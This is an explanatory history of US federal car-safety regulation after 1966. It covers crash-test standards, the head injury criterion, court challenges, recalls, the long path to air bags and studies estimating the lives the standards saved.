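The fines were small. A maker owed up to $1,000 for each car that broke a standard, with a ceiling of $400,000 for a related series of violations, so at the maximum rate, cars beyond the first 400 added nothing to the fine. General Motors executives had told Robert Kennedy that the company's annual profit was $1.7 billion, and at that rate it earned $400,000 in about two hours. Other remedies were more threatening. A federal court could stop the sale of a model that did not comply, and the maker had to buy back unsold cars from its dealers or pay to fix them.

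The Act was much weaker once a car had reached its owner. A maker that found a safety defect had to write to the first buyer by certified mail, describing the defect, the risk and the repair. The Secretary could order such a letter after hearing the maker's side. But the maker did not have to pay for the repair, so the owner might have to. Congress evidently expected to improve safety mainly through the standards.

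### Where the first standards came from

The Secretary had 144 days from the signing of the Act to issue the first standards, which was too little time for original crash research. Congress required the first set to be "based upon existing safety standards".

Some of the existing standards were already federal law. Congress had passed acts on brake fluid in 1962 and seat belts in 1963, and the 1966 Act repealed both but kept their technical standards in force. Another source was the GSA's rules for buying government cars. When an Omaha lawyer later asked about the initial standards, Robert Carter of NHTSA sent a letter discussing a paragraph of Standard 201, which deals with the surfaces that occupants hit inside the car, and enclosed a copy of GSA standard 515/3a. Engineers supplied test methods. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), for example, had published a procedure for hitting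 a steering wheel with a dummy torso in December 1965, nine months before the Act.

The government asked for suggestions on October 8, 1966, and published the initial safety standards on February 3, 1967, according to the library record of the Federal Register's *Initial federal motor vehicle safety standards FMVSS part II* (1967). The standards applied to cars built from the start of 1968.

The first standards therefore mostly spread existing devices and did little to force new technology. Borrowing had an advantage, though, because engineers had already tried out many of the requirements. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) urged the GSA to resume writing advanced standards for government cars, so that the regulator could learn from them before it imposed higher standards on everyone.

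### Two tests for a steering column

A steering column can injure a driver if his chest hits it or if the crash pushes it back into him. Standards 203 and 204 deal with these two dangers separately.

NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 203* (1990) describes how a contracted laboratory checks the first danger on a new car:

1. Technicians weigh the car and record the angle of its steering column.
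2. They drain the fuel, remove the windshield, front doors and front seats, and cut the car in half, because the test rig does not fit inside a whole one. The steering assembly stays mounted as the maker designed it.
3. They drive a torso-shaped block weighing 75 pounds into the steering wheel at 15 miles per hour.
4. Instruments record the force between the block and the steering assembly. It must not exceed 2,500 pounds, apart from peaks that last no more than three thousandths of a second in total.

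A force of 2,500 pounds slows a 75-pound block at about 33 g. At that rate, by the stopping-distance formula given earlier, a block moving at 15 miles per hour stops in about 2.7 inches. The wheel, the column and the block's springy chest must therefore give way by at least that much in total, and in practice by more, since no real structure pushes back with a steady force.

To test for the second danger, engineers crash a whole car head-on into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, with no dummy required. Under Standard 204, which follows NHTSA's *Standard No. 203* (2010) in the federal rulebook, the top of the steering column may not move backwards more than five inches at any moment in the crash. Engineers measure this movement against an undisturbed part of the car.

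Both are performance standards, so neither requires a collapsible column. But such columns were already in production a few months before the standards came out, so it was clear that makers could meet the limits.

The block test is milder than many crashes. At 15 miles per hour the block carries a quarter of the energy it would have at 30, and it cannot show whether a driver's ribs would break. NHTSA has since exempted cars that protect an unbelted driver in a full barrier crash, which tests the whole car instead of one part. In practice, the exempt cars are those with air bags.

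The laboratory's instructions also include a warning to makers that government laboratories sometimes test under slightly easier conditions than the standard sets, to allow for measurement error. A maker that copied only the laboratory's routine might therefore pass the government's test and still sell an illegal car.

### From fitting belts to crashing dummies

Standard 208, on protecting occupants in a crash, began as an equipment standard that required carmakers to fit seat belts. Carmakers were mostly fitting lap belts already, and the requirement did nothing for people who left their belts unfastened.

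The later version appears in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* gave makers three options for cars built between January 1972 and August 1973:

- Protect the occupants by means that required no action from them, and pass the full set of crash tests.
- Fit lap belts with a warning system, and keep the injury readings within limits when dummies wearing only lap belts hit a barrier head-on at 30 miles per hour.
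- Fit lap and shoulder belts in front with a warning system, and show that no part of the belts or their anchorages came apart in a 30 mph barrier crash.

The third option also used dummies, but only as weights to load the belts, so a car could pass even if the dummy's head hit the dashboard hard enough to kill a person. The other two options used the dummy as a measuring instrument, which changed the standard from a rule about parts into a rule about what happened to the occupant.

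Carmakers could still choose ordinary belts until the late 1980s, partly because they had challenged the dummy test in court. The regulator then required automatic protection in stages, starting with 10 percent of each maker's cars in the year from September 1986 and reaching all new cars in September 1989. Automatic belts could meet that requirement. From September 1997, every new car needed air bags for the driver and the front passenger.

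In the full test, a car with a dummy in each outer front seat runs into a rigid barrier at up to 30 miles per hour while sensors record what happens to the head, chest and thighs. *Development of Improved Injury Criteria* (Eppinger, Sun and colleagues, 1999) gives the chest limits for the dummy of an average-sized man as 60 g of acceleration and 76 millimetres of compression. Stopping a chest from 30 miles per hour at a steady 60 g takes six inches, three times the distance the rigid column allowed in the earlier example.

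The chest limits are cruder than they could be. Eppinger's team analysed 71 crash tests on human surrogates, mostly with modern belts and air bags, and found that a formula combining acceleration and compression predicted injuries better than either alone. Some critics feared that this stricter formula would push makers towards more forceful air bags. NHTSA still thought the formula was the better predictor, but acknowledged open questions about the data.

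### The head injury criterion

The limit for the head is harder to set, because the danger depends on both the strength of a blow and its length. A skull can survive a very high acceleration for a thousandth of a second and a much lower one for longer. The head injury criterion, or HIC, combines the two in a single score:

HIC = the maximum, over all intervals from t1 to t2, of (t2 − t1) × (average acceleration during the interval)^2.5

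Time is in seconds and acceleration in g. A computer tries every possible start and end point in the recording and keeps the highest result.

If the head slows at a constant 60 g for 0.036 seconds, the score is 60 to the power 2.5 (about 27,885) multiplied by 0.036, or about 1,004. The historical limit was 1,000, so the car fails. At 59 g, the score would be about 963 and the car would pass.

Because of the exponent, the score depends more on a blow's acceleration than on its duration. Doubling the duration doubles the score, but doubling the acceleration multiplies it by about 5.7. A blow of 120 g therefore reaches the same 1,004 in just over six thousandths of a second.

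The evidence for the formula came from research on skull fractures. In the 1950s, Gurdjian and colleagues noted that about 80 percent of patients with concussion also had a simple skull fracture, so they reasoned that the force needed to crack a cadaver's skull would indicate the force that injures a living brain. Other researchers turned this work into a curve relating acceleration to duration, named after Wayne State University. In 1971, Versace proposed a version of the present formula to fit that curve.

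HIC is thus a rough guide to the risk of skull fracture and of the brain injuries that go with it. Several things are missing from it:

- It uses only the straight-line acceleration of the head, although rotation can injure a brain inside an unbroken skull.
- The dummy's head is a padded aluminium shell, which does not bend as a skull does.
- The data behind it say little about long, gentle stops. If Stapp's head slowed with his rocket sled, the original formula gives him a score of about 2,500, although the ride did him no permanent injury.

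Newman (1980), in *Head Injury Criteria in Automotive Crash Testing*, went further, arguing that no general relationship exists between the measured motion of the head and the injury inside it, and that the concept of HIC was therefore invalid. In 1999, Eppinger and colleagues still conceded that HIC had a "somewhat uncertain relationship with brain injury". They had looked for alternatives, including computer models of the brain, but judged it too early to base a rule on them.

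Newman's objection is strong against using HIC to predict what will happen to a particular person, but weaker against using it as a pass mark. This is because makers lower the score mainly by stopping the head over a longer distance against softer surfaces, which DeHaven's survivors had shown decades earlier protects people. Still, a design could in principle lower its score while making the head rotate more violently, and the formula would not reflect that harm.

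### How the limits changed

The first correction dealt with long stops. In October 1986 NHTSA announced that it planned to count no interval longer than 36 milliseconds, so a steady deceleration below about 60 g would no longer fail a car, however long it lasted. NHTSA rejected a cap of 15 or 17 milliseconds with the same limit of 1,000 because it did not want to make the standard much easier to meet. In the crash tests then available, a 17-millisecond cap would have cut the failure rate from 46 to 35 percent.

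The carmakers' association later suggested limiting the HIC calculation to 15 milliseconds and lowering the limit on the score to 700. It pointed out that in the original experiments, no skull had fractured in a blow that lasted more than 13 milliseconds by the HIC calculation. NHTSA proposed this change in 1999 and adopted it in 2000. Its effect on a car's result depends on the kind of blow, as these invented examples show.

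| Steady blow to the head | Old score (limit 1,000) | New score (limit 700) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 g for 36 milliseconds | 1,004, fails | 418, passes |
| 80 g for 20 milliseconds | 1,145, fails | 859, fails |
| 100 g for 8 milliseconds | 800, passes | 800, fails |

The new rule is stricter about short, sharp impacts and more lenient about long, steady ones. In crash tests, the two rules were almost equally strict. Of 295 tests that Eppinger and colleagues examined, 260 passed both rules and 18 failed both, while 10 failed only the new rule and 7 failed only the old one.

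The limits for children had much less evidence behind them, and nobody could run the experiments that would have settled them. For a one-year-old, NHTSA had to scale the adult limit using the size of the head and the strength of its tissues. Depending on which tissue it used, or whether it ignored tissue strength, the old limit of 1,000 became 138, 659 or 1,344. The 1999 proposal set a limit of 390 on the new scale, after further computer modelling and some engineering judgement.

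NHTSA extended the crash tests in the same 2000 rule. Until then the barrier test had used only a dummy of an average-sized man, so a car could meet the standard and still be dangerous to a child in the front seat. Air bags had killed some of the people this dummy did not represent, so the new tests added dummies of a small woman and of children aged six, three and one.

### What made a standard enforceable

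The steering-column rules had everything a regulator needed. Researchers had identified the hazard in the 1950s. Any competent laboratory could repeat the SAE's block test, the limit was numerical, and working columns were already in production. If a manufacturer and the government disagreed about a car, they could repeat the test by cutting another one in half and hitting its steering wheel.

The Corvair's handling was harder to regulate because NHTSA had no validated test for it. Without one, NHTSA would have had difficulty defending any limit on handling as objective.

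The dummy test in Standard 208 addressed a clear hazard and set numerical limits. But when the regulator first wrote the test, the air bag, the remedy that needed no action from occupants, was not yet in ordinary production. Critics could also challenge the dummy, because if two dummies built to the same description gave different readings, a car might pass in the maker's laboratory and fail in the government's.

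NHTSA dealt with this by writing the dummy's specification into law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Anthropomorphic Test Devices*, first issued in August 1973, describes the dummies as tools for measuring how well a car protects its occupants. The specification became so detailed that the current Code requires a technician to tighten each limb joint until it can barely hold the limb's weight when the limb is stretched out horizontally. Without such details, a maker could blame a failed test on a loose elbow, though the details don't establish whether a score of 1,000 is the right limit.

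## Why did the regulator turn from standards to recalls?

Mashaw and Harfst argue that NHTSA turned from standards to recalls because judges made standards hard to issue and recalls easy to order. The regulator lost six of the first ten court cases about its rules, which ran from 1968 to 1978, but won a series of cases about recalls in roughly the same years. One of the losses was over a vaguely specified crash dummy, which led NHTSA to specify later dummies down to the tightness of their limb joints. Congress had created the regulator to make carmakers develop safety technology, but by the mid-1980s it had almost stopped writing major standards. Most scholars of administrative law accept Mashaw and Harfst's account, though the court record supports it better than the number of rules issued does.

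### A rule that failed over its dummy

The lawsuit concerned a version of Standard 208 that required passive restraints, which protect people automatically. The air bag was the main candidate. Seat belts were extremely effective when worn. In a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents, nobody wearing both lap and shoulder belts died in a crash below 60 miles per hour. But only 20 to 30 percent of people used lap belts, and 1 to 5 percent used both. The regulator decided that it could not count on people to buckle up, and by early 1972 its rule required full passive protection in every car from August 1975.

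In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit appeals court rejected the carmakers' argument that the regulator could require only devices that already existed. The judges held that the Act allowed standards that makers could meet only by developing new technology, that air bags were developed enough to be practicable, and that the choice between belts and air bags was the regulator's to make.

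The regulator won on the large questions but lost on the test dummy. It had borrowed a specification written by engineers for a research tool. That specification allowed the dummy's neck to be stiff or floppy, which changed the forces on the head, and the chest and skull could vary too. The regulator did not deny this, but promised a better dummy later and offered not to penalise a maker if differences between dummies explained a failed test. The majority replied that this left the result to officials' opinion, when the Act required objective standards. They told the regulator to delay passive restraints until a reasonable time after it had specified a proper dummy. The third judge, William Miller, warned that this would postpone a promising device indefinitely.

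The majority's point was fair, since the government could fine a carmaker for failing a test that the carmaker could not reproduce. The defect was fixable, and a new dummy specification came out in August 1973, but by then the rule no longer had a timetable.

### Evidence that only a rule could produce

Other courts asked for evidence that was harder to supply. Carmakers could sue as soon as the regulator issued a standard, so judges had to decide whether it was practicable before anyone had tried to comply with it.

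In *H & H Tire Company v. United States Department of Transportation* (1972), the Seventh Circuit threw out the regulator's endurance and high-speed tests for retreads, which are worn tires with a new tread fused on. American firms made about fifty million retreads a year. In the industry's own trials, 28 percent failed the endurance test and 17 percent failed the high-speed test. The regulator had not worked out what a redesign would cost the country's 8,500 retreaders, most of them small businesses, and it had little evidence that laboratory wheel tests predicted how tires would perform on the road. It was reasonable to ask for this information about a product already in use. One judge added that more expensive retreads would lead some drivers to keep using bald tires. NHTSA later told a correspondent that what remained of the standard dealt mainly with the choice and processing of casings,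 tread-wear indicators and labels.

New technology was different, and the clearest example is antilock brakes for heavy trucks. In 1970 the regulator announced that it would require trucks to stop from 60 miles per hour within 216 feet without locking their wheels. Under pressure from the industry, it relaxed the limit several times, to 293 feet by 1976. The truck maker PACCAR sued anyway. In 1978 another appeals court ruled that the regulator needed more convincing data from trucks with antilock brakes "in use" before it could enforce the rule.

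The rule had created the market for antilock truck brakes, and the court's ruling ended it. One American supplier's output fell from about 180,000 units a year before the decision to about 500 by 1984. With hardly any new antilock trucks on American roads, nobody could collect the data the court wanted. The evidence eventually came from abroad, where by 1991 trucks had 1.5 million antilock units in Europe and 900,000 in Australia. NHTSA required the brakes in 1995, and in 2009 it cut the stopping distance allowed for most tractor-trailers to 250 feet, about what it had proposed in 1971.

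The government could have broken this circle earlier by buying the equipment for its own vehicles, roughly as the NTSB had recommended for cars in 1970. Using it on a few thousand federal trucks would have produced a record of failures and repairs without putting the whole industry at risk.

### Why recalls were easier

To order a recall, the regulator had to show only that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed. It didn't need to prove why they had failed, or that anyone had been hurt. A failure counted even if owners had overloaded the car, as long as the maker could have foreseen the overloading. Courts accepted this theory in several cases against General Motors and Ford in the mid-1970s, over parts such as wheels, wipers and seat backs. The 1988 ruling on locking rear brakes showed the theory's limits.

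Congress also strengthened recalls in 1974, with amendments that required makers to repair defects free of charge, which the original Act had not done, and gave the regulator power to demand documents and inspect plants. At about the same time, White House economists began to examine the costs and benefits of proposed standards, but not of recalls. Makers recalled about 15 million vehicles in the five years to 1970 and more than 39 million in the five years to 1980.

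These recalls probably did not do much for safety. In a 2008 survey for Congress, NHTSA attributed 130 of 5,471 crashes, or 2.4 percent, to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those vehicles had worn tires or brakes that the owner had neglected. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that there is no solid evidence that the benefits of recalls come close to their costs. They also cite a contrary 2011 estimate by the economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benitez-Silva that recalling a model reduced its accidents by about 10 percent on average. The NHTSA survey also counted only what caused crashes, so it would miss defects that hurt people once a crash has begun, such as the air bag inflators, fitted to tens of millions of American cars, that could explode and injure occupants.

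### The car that would not start

The ignition interlock prevented a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Lee Iacocca of Ford, who had said that safety did not sell cars, championed it. The regulator had not wanted the interlock, but added it to Standard 208 as a temporary alternative to passive restraints after Ford officials met President Nixon. The Sixth Circuit later rejected the standard's crash-test dummy but left the interlock option in place, so makers fitted interlocks to their 1974 models.

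Drivers hated the seat-belt interlock and complained to Congress in huge numbers. Supporters estimated that interlocks might save ten thousand lives a year, which was probably optimistic. In October 1974 Congress banned the interlock, along with any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. It also gave itself a veto over future safety standards, a power the courts later found unconstitutional.

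The same set of amendments strengthened recalls. This makes political sense, because owners could get a free repair or ignore the recall, whereas the interlock required them to buckle their seat belts every time they wanted to drive. Most of the first standards had required nothing of drivers, as Nader had wanted. The public revolt of 1974 was therefore weak evidence that people objected to design rules in general, but it made Congress and the regulator much more nervous about them.

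### Twenty-eight years to an air bag in every car

The regulator first proposed air bags in July 1969. The deadline then moved as follows.

| Decision | When cars would need passive protection |
|---|---|
| First notice, July 1969 | January 1972 |
| Proposal of 1970 | January 1973 |
| Rule of November 1970 | July 1973 in front seats, July 1974 in all seats |
| Rule as it stood in early 1972 | August 1975 |
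| Order by Transportation Secretary Brock Adams, 1977 | 1982 to 1984 models, largest cars first |
| Cancellation by the Reagan administration, 1981 | Never |
| Rule after the Supreme Court's decision | September 1986 to September 1989, with automatic belts allowed |
| Act of Congress, 1991 | Air bags in both front positions of all new cars from September 1997 |

The early delays were mostly concessions to the carmakers, who still complained that the rule kept changing. Some seemed ready to go ahead. In 1970 General Motors announced that all its 1975 cars would have passive protection as standard equipment.

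A conservative legal foundation then attacked Adams's order on the grounds that passive restraints had not proved effective, while Nader's side argued that the law did not allow them to be introduced so gradually. An appeals court upheld the order in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979), but Congress, in its 1978 and 1979 spending bills, barred the regulator from spending money to enforce the standard.

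President Reagan took office in 1981 promising to relieve the car industry of regulation, and NHTSA cancelled the rule that October. Its argument had some merit. Most carmakers planned to comply by installing automatic belts that drivers could unbuckle, and people who ignored ordinary belts would probably unbuckle these too. The rule might then raise car prices and save hardly anyone.

The insurer State Farm was among those who sued over the cancellation, and in 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled it arbitrary. NHTSA had not explained why, if detachable belts were the problem, it did not require air bags or non-detachable belts instead. The decision, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, established that a regulator needs as good a reason to cancel a rule as to make one. It did not order anyone to install air bags, and by the time Congress did so in 1991, makers already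 planned to fit them on both sides of 90 percent of their 1995 passenger vehicles.

Air bags inflate with great force, and they soon killed some small children and short drivers who were only inches away. By May 2000 NHTSA had identified 158 deaths caused by air bags, including those of 92 children. Carmakers said the standard had forced them to use powerful inflators, but NHTSA replied that the standard had left them free to design gentler ones. Both had known about the danger for decades. In 1972 the Sixth Circuit had noted that one supplier, Eaton, expected to solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard "in the near future".

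These deaths are the best defence of the judges who wanted evidence from the road before a device became compulsory. But the delay did not produce that evidence, because carmakers installed few air bags before the 1990s. Requiring air bags in perhaps one car in twenty in the 1970s might have exposed the danger to children while few cars had them. Ford had already begun a similar trial with 200 cars for the insurer Allstate, but that was far too few to reveal a rare cause of death.

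### A quiet agency, then a cautious one

Mashaw and Harfst call the years from 1987 to 2002 the "Ice Age" of rulemaking. NHTSA calculated that about 98 percent of the cost that federal standards added to a 2001 car came from standards in force for 1974 models, or from later improvements to the rules on occupant restraint and side impacts. Most of the other rules of the period cost almost nothing, and NHTSA could not show that they did much good.

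By this time the courts were only one of several obstacles. Reagan's appointees usually responded to staff proposals by asking for more research rather than rejecting them. An engineer recalled that the first appointee, Raymond Peck, kept returning a proposal for a child-safety hook that cost a dollar and asking for one that cost 97 cents. Nearly a third of the professional staff left. John Dingell, whose district included Ford's headquarters, chaired the House committee that handled car safety from 1981 to 1995 and blocked nearly every bill that would have made NHTSA act.

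Congress began ordering new standards in 1991, and did so much more often after 2000. NHTSA issued eight major rules between 2003 and 2013, and they largely required what makers were already doing or could easily do. The most valuable rule required electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, on nearly all light vehicles by 2012. Makers had put it on 29 percent of their 2006 vehicles and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011, and 98 percent of existing systems already met the rule's technical standard. Ford had announced before the rule came out that it would fit the system to every vehicle. Mashaw and Harfst extend the trend and estimate that the industry would have reached full adoption between 2012 and 2015 without the rule.

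That may be a little harsh. A rule that brings a life-saving device forward by two years is worth having, especially since cheap cars tend to get such devices last. But it is much less ambitious than ordering an industry to develop the air bag.

Congress told NHTSA to consider requiring power windows that reverse when they meet an obstacle, although earlier rules on switches had already dealt with most of the danger. In 2009 NHTSA proposed to require the feature only on windows that close at a single touch. Effectively all of those already had it, so NHTSA reported that the rule would have no costs and no benefits. NHTSA withdrew the proposal after complaints from Congress.

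Carmakers had little reason to fight rules like these. In the three decades to 2015, courts decided only seven challenges to NHTSA's safety rules. No major manufacturer brought any of them, and four came from people who wanted stronger rules.

### Did rulemaking really slow down?

Coglianese (2013), a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the most detailed challenge to this history in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*. He told a Senate subcommittee that if the court defeats of 1972 had paralysed the regulator, its output should have fallen in 1973. Instead, it issued an average of 56 rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before 1972. Output dropped to 19 rules a year between 1977 and 1986, but proposals for new rules had already fallen sharply after October 1974, which points to the interlock vote rather than the courts as the cause.

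His recall figures also fit the theory poorly. He counted only the defect recalls that the regulator started, since manufacturers start many others. These recalls fell just after the regulator lost its rulemaking cases in 1972. They rose briefly after it won its recall cases, then fell again for several years.

Coglianese suggests more ordinary explanations. NHTSA had 46 standards by 1974, covering nearly every part of a car, so there was less left to regulate. Public support had weakened, and the agency's budget had been shrinking in real terms since 1972. He also cites a study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee of the whole federal government from 1983 to 2006, which found that agencies facing many lawsuits issued rules somewhat faster than others. That study has limited relevance to NHTSA because it begins after the decline in the agency's standard-setting.

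Two of his other statistics are weaker than they seem. He reports that NHTSA won 61 percent of 23 court cases. But in his list, the agency won four of the ten cases decided up to 1978 and ten of the thirteen decided later, as one would expect if it had stopped issuing the rules that carmakers most wanted to fight. He also reports that safety standards added an average of $760 to the cost of a car in 1991 to 2001, compared with $268 in 1968 to 1978. But according to NHTSA's cost breakdown, air bags and the side-impact test account for nearly all of the increase between 1974 and 2001 models, and the air bag rule dated from 1969.

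Mashaw and Harfst reply, correctly, that the number of rules reveals little about what the rules demand. An amendment to a labelling requirement and an order to develop air bags each count as one rule. They also show that between the two decades to 1985 and the three decades after, recalls grew about twice as fast as the number of vehicles on the road. But most of that growth came long after the court cases of the 1970s, so the figures are weak evidence that the courts caused it.

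Coglianese is probably right that the 1972 decisions did not stop the regulator from issuing rules, and that the interlock did more damage. Mashaw and Harfst are more convincing about which kind of rule disappeared. The regulator made two serious attempts to force new technology, air bags and antilock truck brakes, and lost each case the first time it reached a court. When the political scientist Marissa Golden interviewed the regulator's staff about a decade later, they still wanted to avoid another such embarrassment.

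### When safety began to sell

By the 2000s many buyers were willing to pay for safety, though Congress had acted in 1966 on the belief that they would not. NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program crash-tests new models and publishes the results as star ratings so buyers can compare them. In 2003 the carmakers' association promised better protection in side impacts before NHTSA or Congress had ordered it. Rear-view cameras spread quickly because drivers wanted help with parking.

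Competition between carmakers on safety is a partial defence of the later, cautious rules, because it leaves the regulator less to force. Regulation may also have helped to create the market for safety. Buyers cannot compare cars without a common test, and the government had spent years developing dummies and crash procedures for its standards. But makers also feared lawsuits if they left out a device that their rivals fitted. Mashaw and Harfst acknowledge that very little is known about where the market came from or how far it reaches, and they doubt that it can wholly replace compulsory standards.

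### What the vote in 1966 left unsettled

The Act's main criteria for a standard stayed the same while the regulator wrote dozens of standards in eight years, then very few important ones for almost thirty, then a series that carmakers hardly noticed. Campaigners for a safety law can expect the contest to continue after it passes, over test methods, budgets, appointments and lawsuits, where the industry has more staff and more patience than the public.

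Congress can settle some of this in the law itself. Because Congress set a deadline for the first standards, they appeared within days of it, and the regulator finally completed the air bag and truck brake rules after Congress set timetables in 1991. A direct order from Congress also protects a rule in court. When judges struck down part of a tire-labelling rule in 1974, they upheld the parts that Congress had specifically required. The risk is that legislators may order the wrong thing, as the power-window episode shows.

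Where the law sets no deadline, doing nothing is usually the safest course for a regulator, because courts overturn rules far more readily than they order new ones. Joan Claybrook, a former associate of Nader's, ran NHTSA under President Carter and began work on many rules. Many were still unfinished when Reagan took office, and the *State Farm* decision protected only finished rules, so her successors did not have to complete the rest.

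## Did the standards save lives?

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for NHTSA, estimates that safety technology in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The total includes lives saved by devices that carmakers fitted before the 1966 Act or without any rule, so it does not measure the Act's effect alone. Seat belts, which protect only the people who wear them, account for more than half of the lives saved.

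To judge the Act, we need to know whether the devices work, whether the law spread them sooner than carmakers would have on their own, and whether the result was worth the cost. The evidence is strong on the devices, much weaker on the timing, and fairly strong on the cost.

### Counting people who did not die

No record shows which crash survivors would have died in an older car, so Kahane started with recorded deaths. The federal Fatality Analysis Reporting System has covered every fatal crash in the country since 1975. NHTSA had also published 82 evaluations of particular devices and rules. A typical evaluation compared the crash records of cars built just before and just after a model received a device.

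Each evaluation gives the percentage by which a device reduces deaths. To show how these percentages combine, Kahane uses the example of 1,000 unbelted drivers of cars with 1960 equipment who die in frontal collisions with other vehicles.

| Equipment | Reduction in deaths | Drivers who still die | Lives saved by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 car, no belt worn | – | 1,000 | – |
| Add an energy-absorbing steering column | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
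| Add a lap and shoulder belt, and wear it | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Add an air bag | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

The study runs this calculation backwards. If the database contains 381 belted drivers who died in such crashes in 1999 cars, which had all three devices, then 510 would have died without the air bags, 879 without the air bags or belts, and 1,000 if the cars had also had rigid steering columns. The 381 recorded deaths therefore imply that the three devices prevented another 619.

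Kahane's model doesn't count anyone twice, because each percentage measures what a device adds to a car that already has the earlier ones. But each device's share of the total depends partly on the order in which the model removes the devices. NHTSA officially estimates that 12,174 more people would have died in 2012 if nobody had worn a belt. The model's figure for lives saved by belts that year is higher, at 15,485, because it first removes newer devices such as stability control, which leaves more people in crashes where a belt would matter.

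Kahane calls the assumption that these survivors exist "a leap of faith". He also acknowledges that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, which would have saved some of the same people. The regulator was also assessing its own programme, although some of its evaluations found that a device had no significant effect on deaths.

The estimated number of lives saved each year rose from 115 in 1960 to a peak of 30,312 in 2007, then fell to 27,621 in 2012. Stability control was among the largest contributors, although it was still new in 2012.

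| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | How it reached cars |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | Standard by the 1966 models, then compulsory; use rose with state laws from the mid-1980s |
| Energy-absorbing steering assemblies | 79,989 | In production at three of the four big makers just before the first standards |
| Frontal air bags | 42,856 | Rare before the 1990s, compulsory from September 1997 |
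| Stronger door locks and hinges | 42,135 | Makers improved them in the 1960s under industry standards, which the government later adopted |
| Safer instrument panels and head padding | 34,477 | Makers redesigned the panels without a specific rule; an upgraded standard added padding from 1999 |
| Side-impact protection | 32,288 | A mixture of federal tests and early fitting by makers |
| Electronic stability control | 6,169 | On many new vehicles before a rule covered nearly all of them by 2012 |

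*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) extended the work to 2019 and estimated a total of more than 860,000 lives saved since 1968, including 40,099 in 2019.

Lives saved grew fastest between 1984 and 1988, when Kahane's annual figure rose from 4,835 to 11,292. New equipment contributed little to this growth, which came as states passed laws requiring people to wear the belts already in their cars. Belt use rose from below 15 percent in 1983 to above 80 percent by 2007. Much of the benefit of the most valuable equipment standard therefore came only after states also regulated people's behavior, the kind of measure Nader had hoped not to rely on.

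### Deaths per mile were already falling

American traffic deaths fell from 150 per billion kilometres travelled in 1921 to 9.4 in 2002, according to *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries*. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put the average decline at 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010.

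The decline in deaths per mile did not speed up after the Act. The rate fell by about 3.7 percent a year between 1947 and 1961, based on the figures given earlier. It fell by about 2.6 percent a year from 1964 to 2025, to 1.10 per 100 million miles, the latest estimate in Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). The earlier decline makes it hard to credit the Act with the whole fall since 1966.

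The standards may still have had an effect, because the trend would not have continued by itself. Earlier progress came from changes such as better roads, hydraulic brakes and safety glass, and many of those gains could be made only once. Further progress needed new causes, which may have included safer cars.

According to Kahane, the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012. Vehicle technology, including greater use of seat belts, cut the risk by 56 percent, and everything else cut it by 57 percent. Together, these reductions left about 19 percent of the original rate (0.44 × 0.43). By this reckoning, vehicles account for about half of the improvement.

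Most of the improvement from causes other than safer vehicles came between 1965 and 1975, when the baby boomers grew out of their most dangerous driving years and many interstate highways opened. In 1975 the average vehicle on the road was still less than 10 percent safer than a 1960 one, because many old cars remained in use. Between 1983 and 2012, most of the improvement came from safer vehicles and greater belt use. The standards therefore probably contributed little to the fall in the death rate during the Act's first decade, although that fall looks like the best evidence for the Act.

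### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers would offset some of the benefit of safer cars by driving less carefully. A driver who hurries saves time but risks injury. If a padded dashboard makes a crash less harmful to him, he may hurry more. Pedestrians get no protection from the dashboard but face the faster car. If Peltzman was right, deaths inside cars should fall by less than engineers expect, while deaths outside them rise.

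In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) used national statistics to test whether the standards saved lives. He related past death rates to factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers, then used the pattern from before 1966 to predict death rates without the standards. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the new devices, but actual deaths were close to his prediction, as if the devices had made no difference. He found that the standards saved some occupants' lives, but that increases in pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents fully offset this gain.

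His theory did not require the two effects to cancel exactly, according to an essay on the economics website Econlib, and he was not weighing the costs of the rules against their benefits. The complete offset came from his data, and that finding has not held up well.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had grouped motorcyclists with other victims outside cars, so a change in motorcycling could make it look as if car drivers had become more reckless. Using the same kind of model, but separating motorcycles from cars and removing some doubtful measures, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrians. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but concluded that the engineering effects "appear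 to swamp the behavioural responses".

Kahane's later figures suggest that the effect Peltzman was looking for was still too small to see easily in national totals. In 1972, the last year Peltzman studied, safety technology prevented only about 5 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in cars and light trucks, because most cars were still old and few people wore belts. Peltzman was looking for an effect of about 20 percent, probably about four times the real one. Even if he was right that the promised saving had not arrived, he may have been wrong to blame drivers for it.

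The dispute continues. Maheshri and Winston argue that studies like NHTSA's cannot establish cause, because they include only people who crashed. A common method compares a belted driver with an unbelted passenger in the same car. Both experience the same impact, so differences in speed and severity largely cancel out. But the method can't show whether wearing the belt made the driver go faster, and it leaves out trips that ended safely. Maheshri and Winston think this makes it unfit for setting policy.

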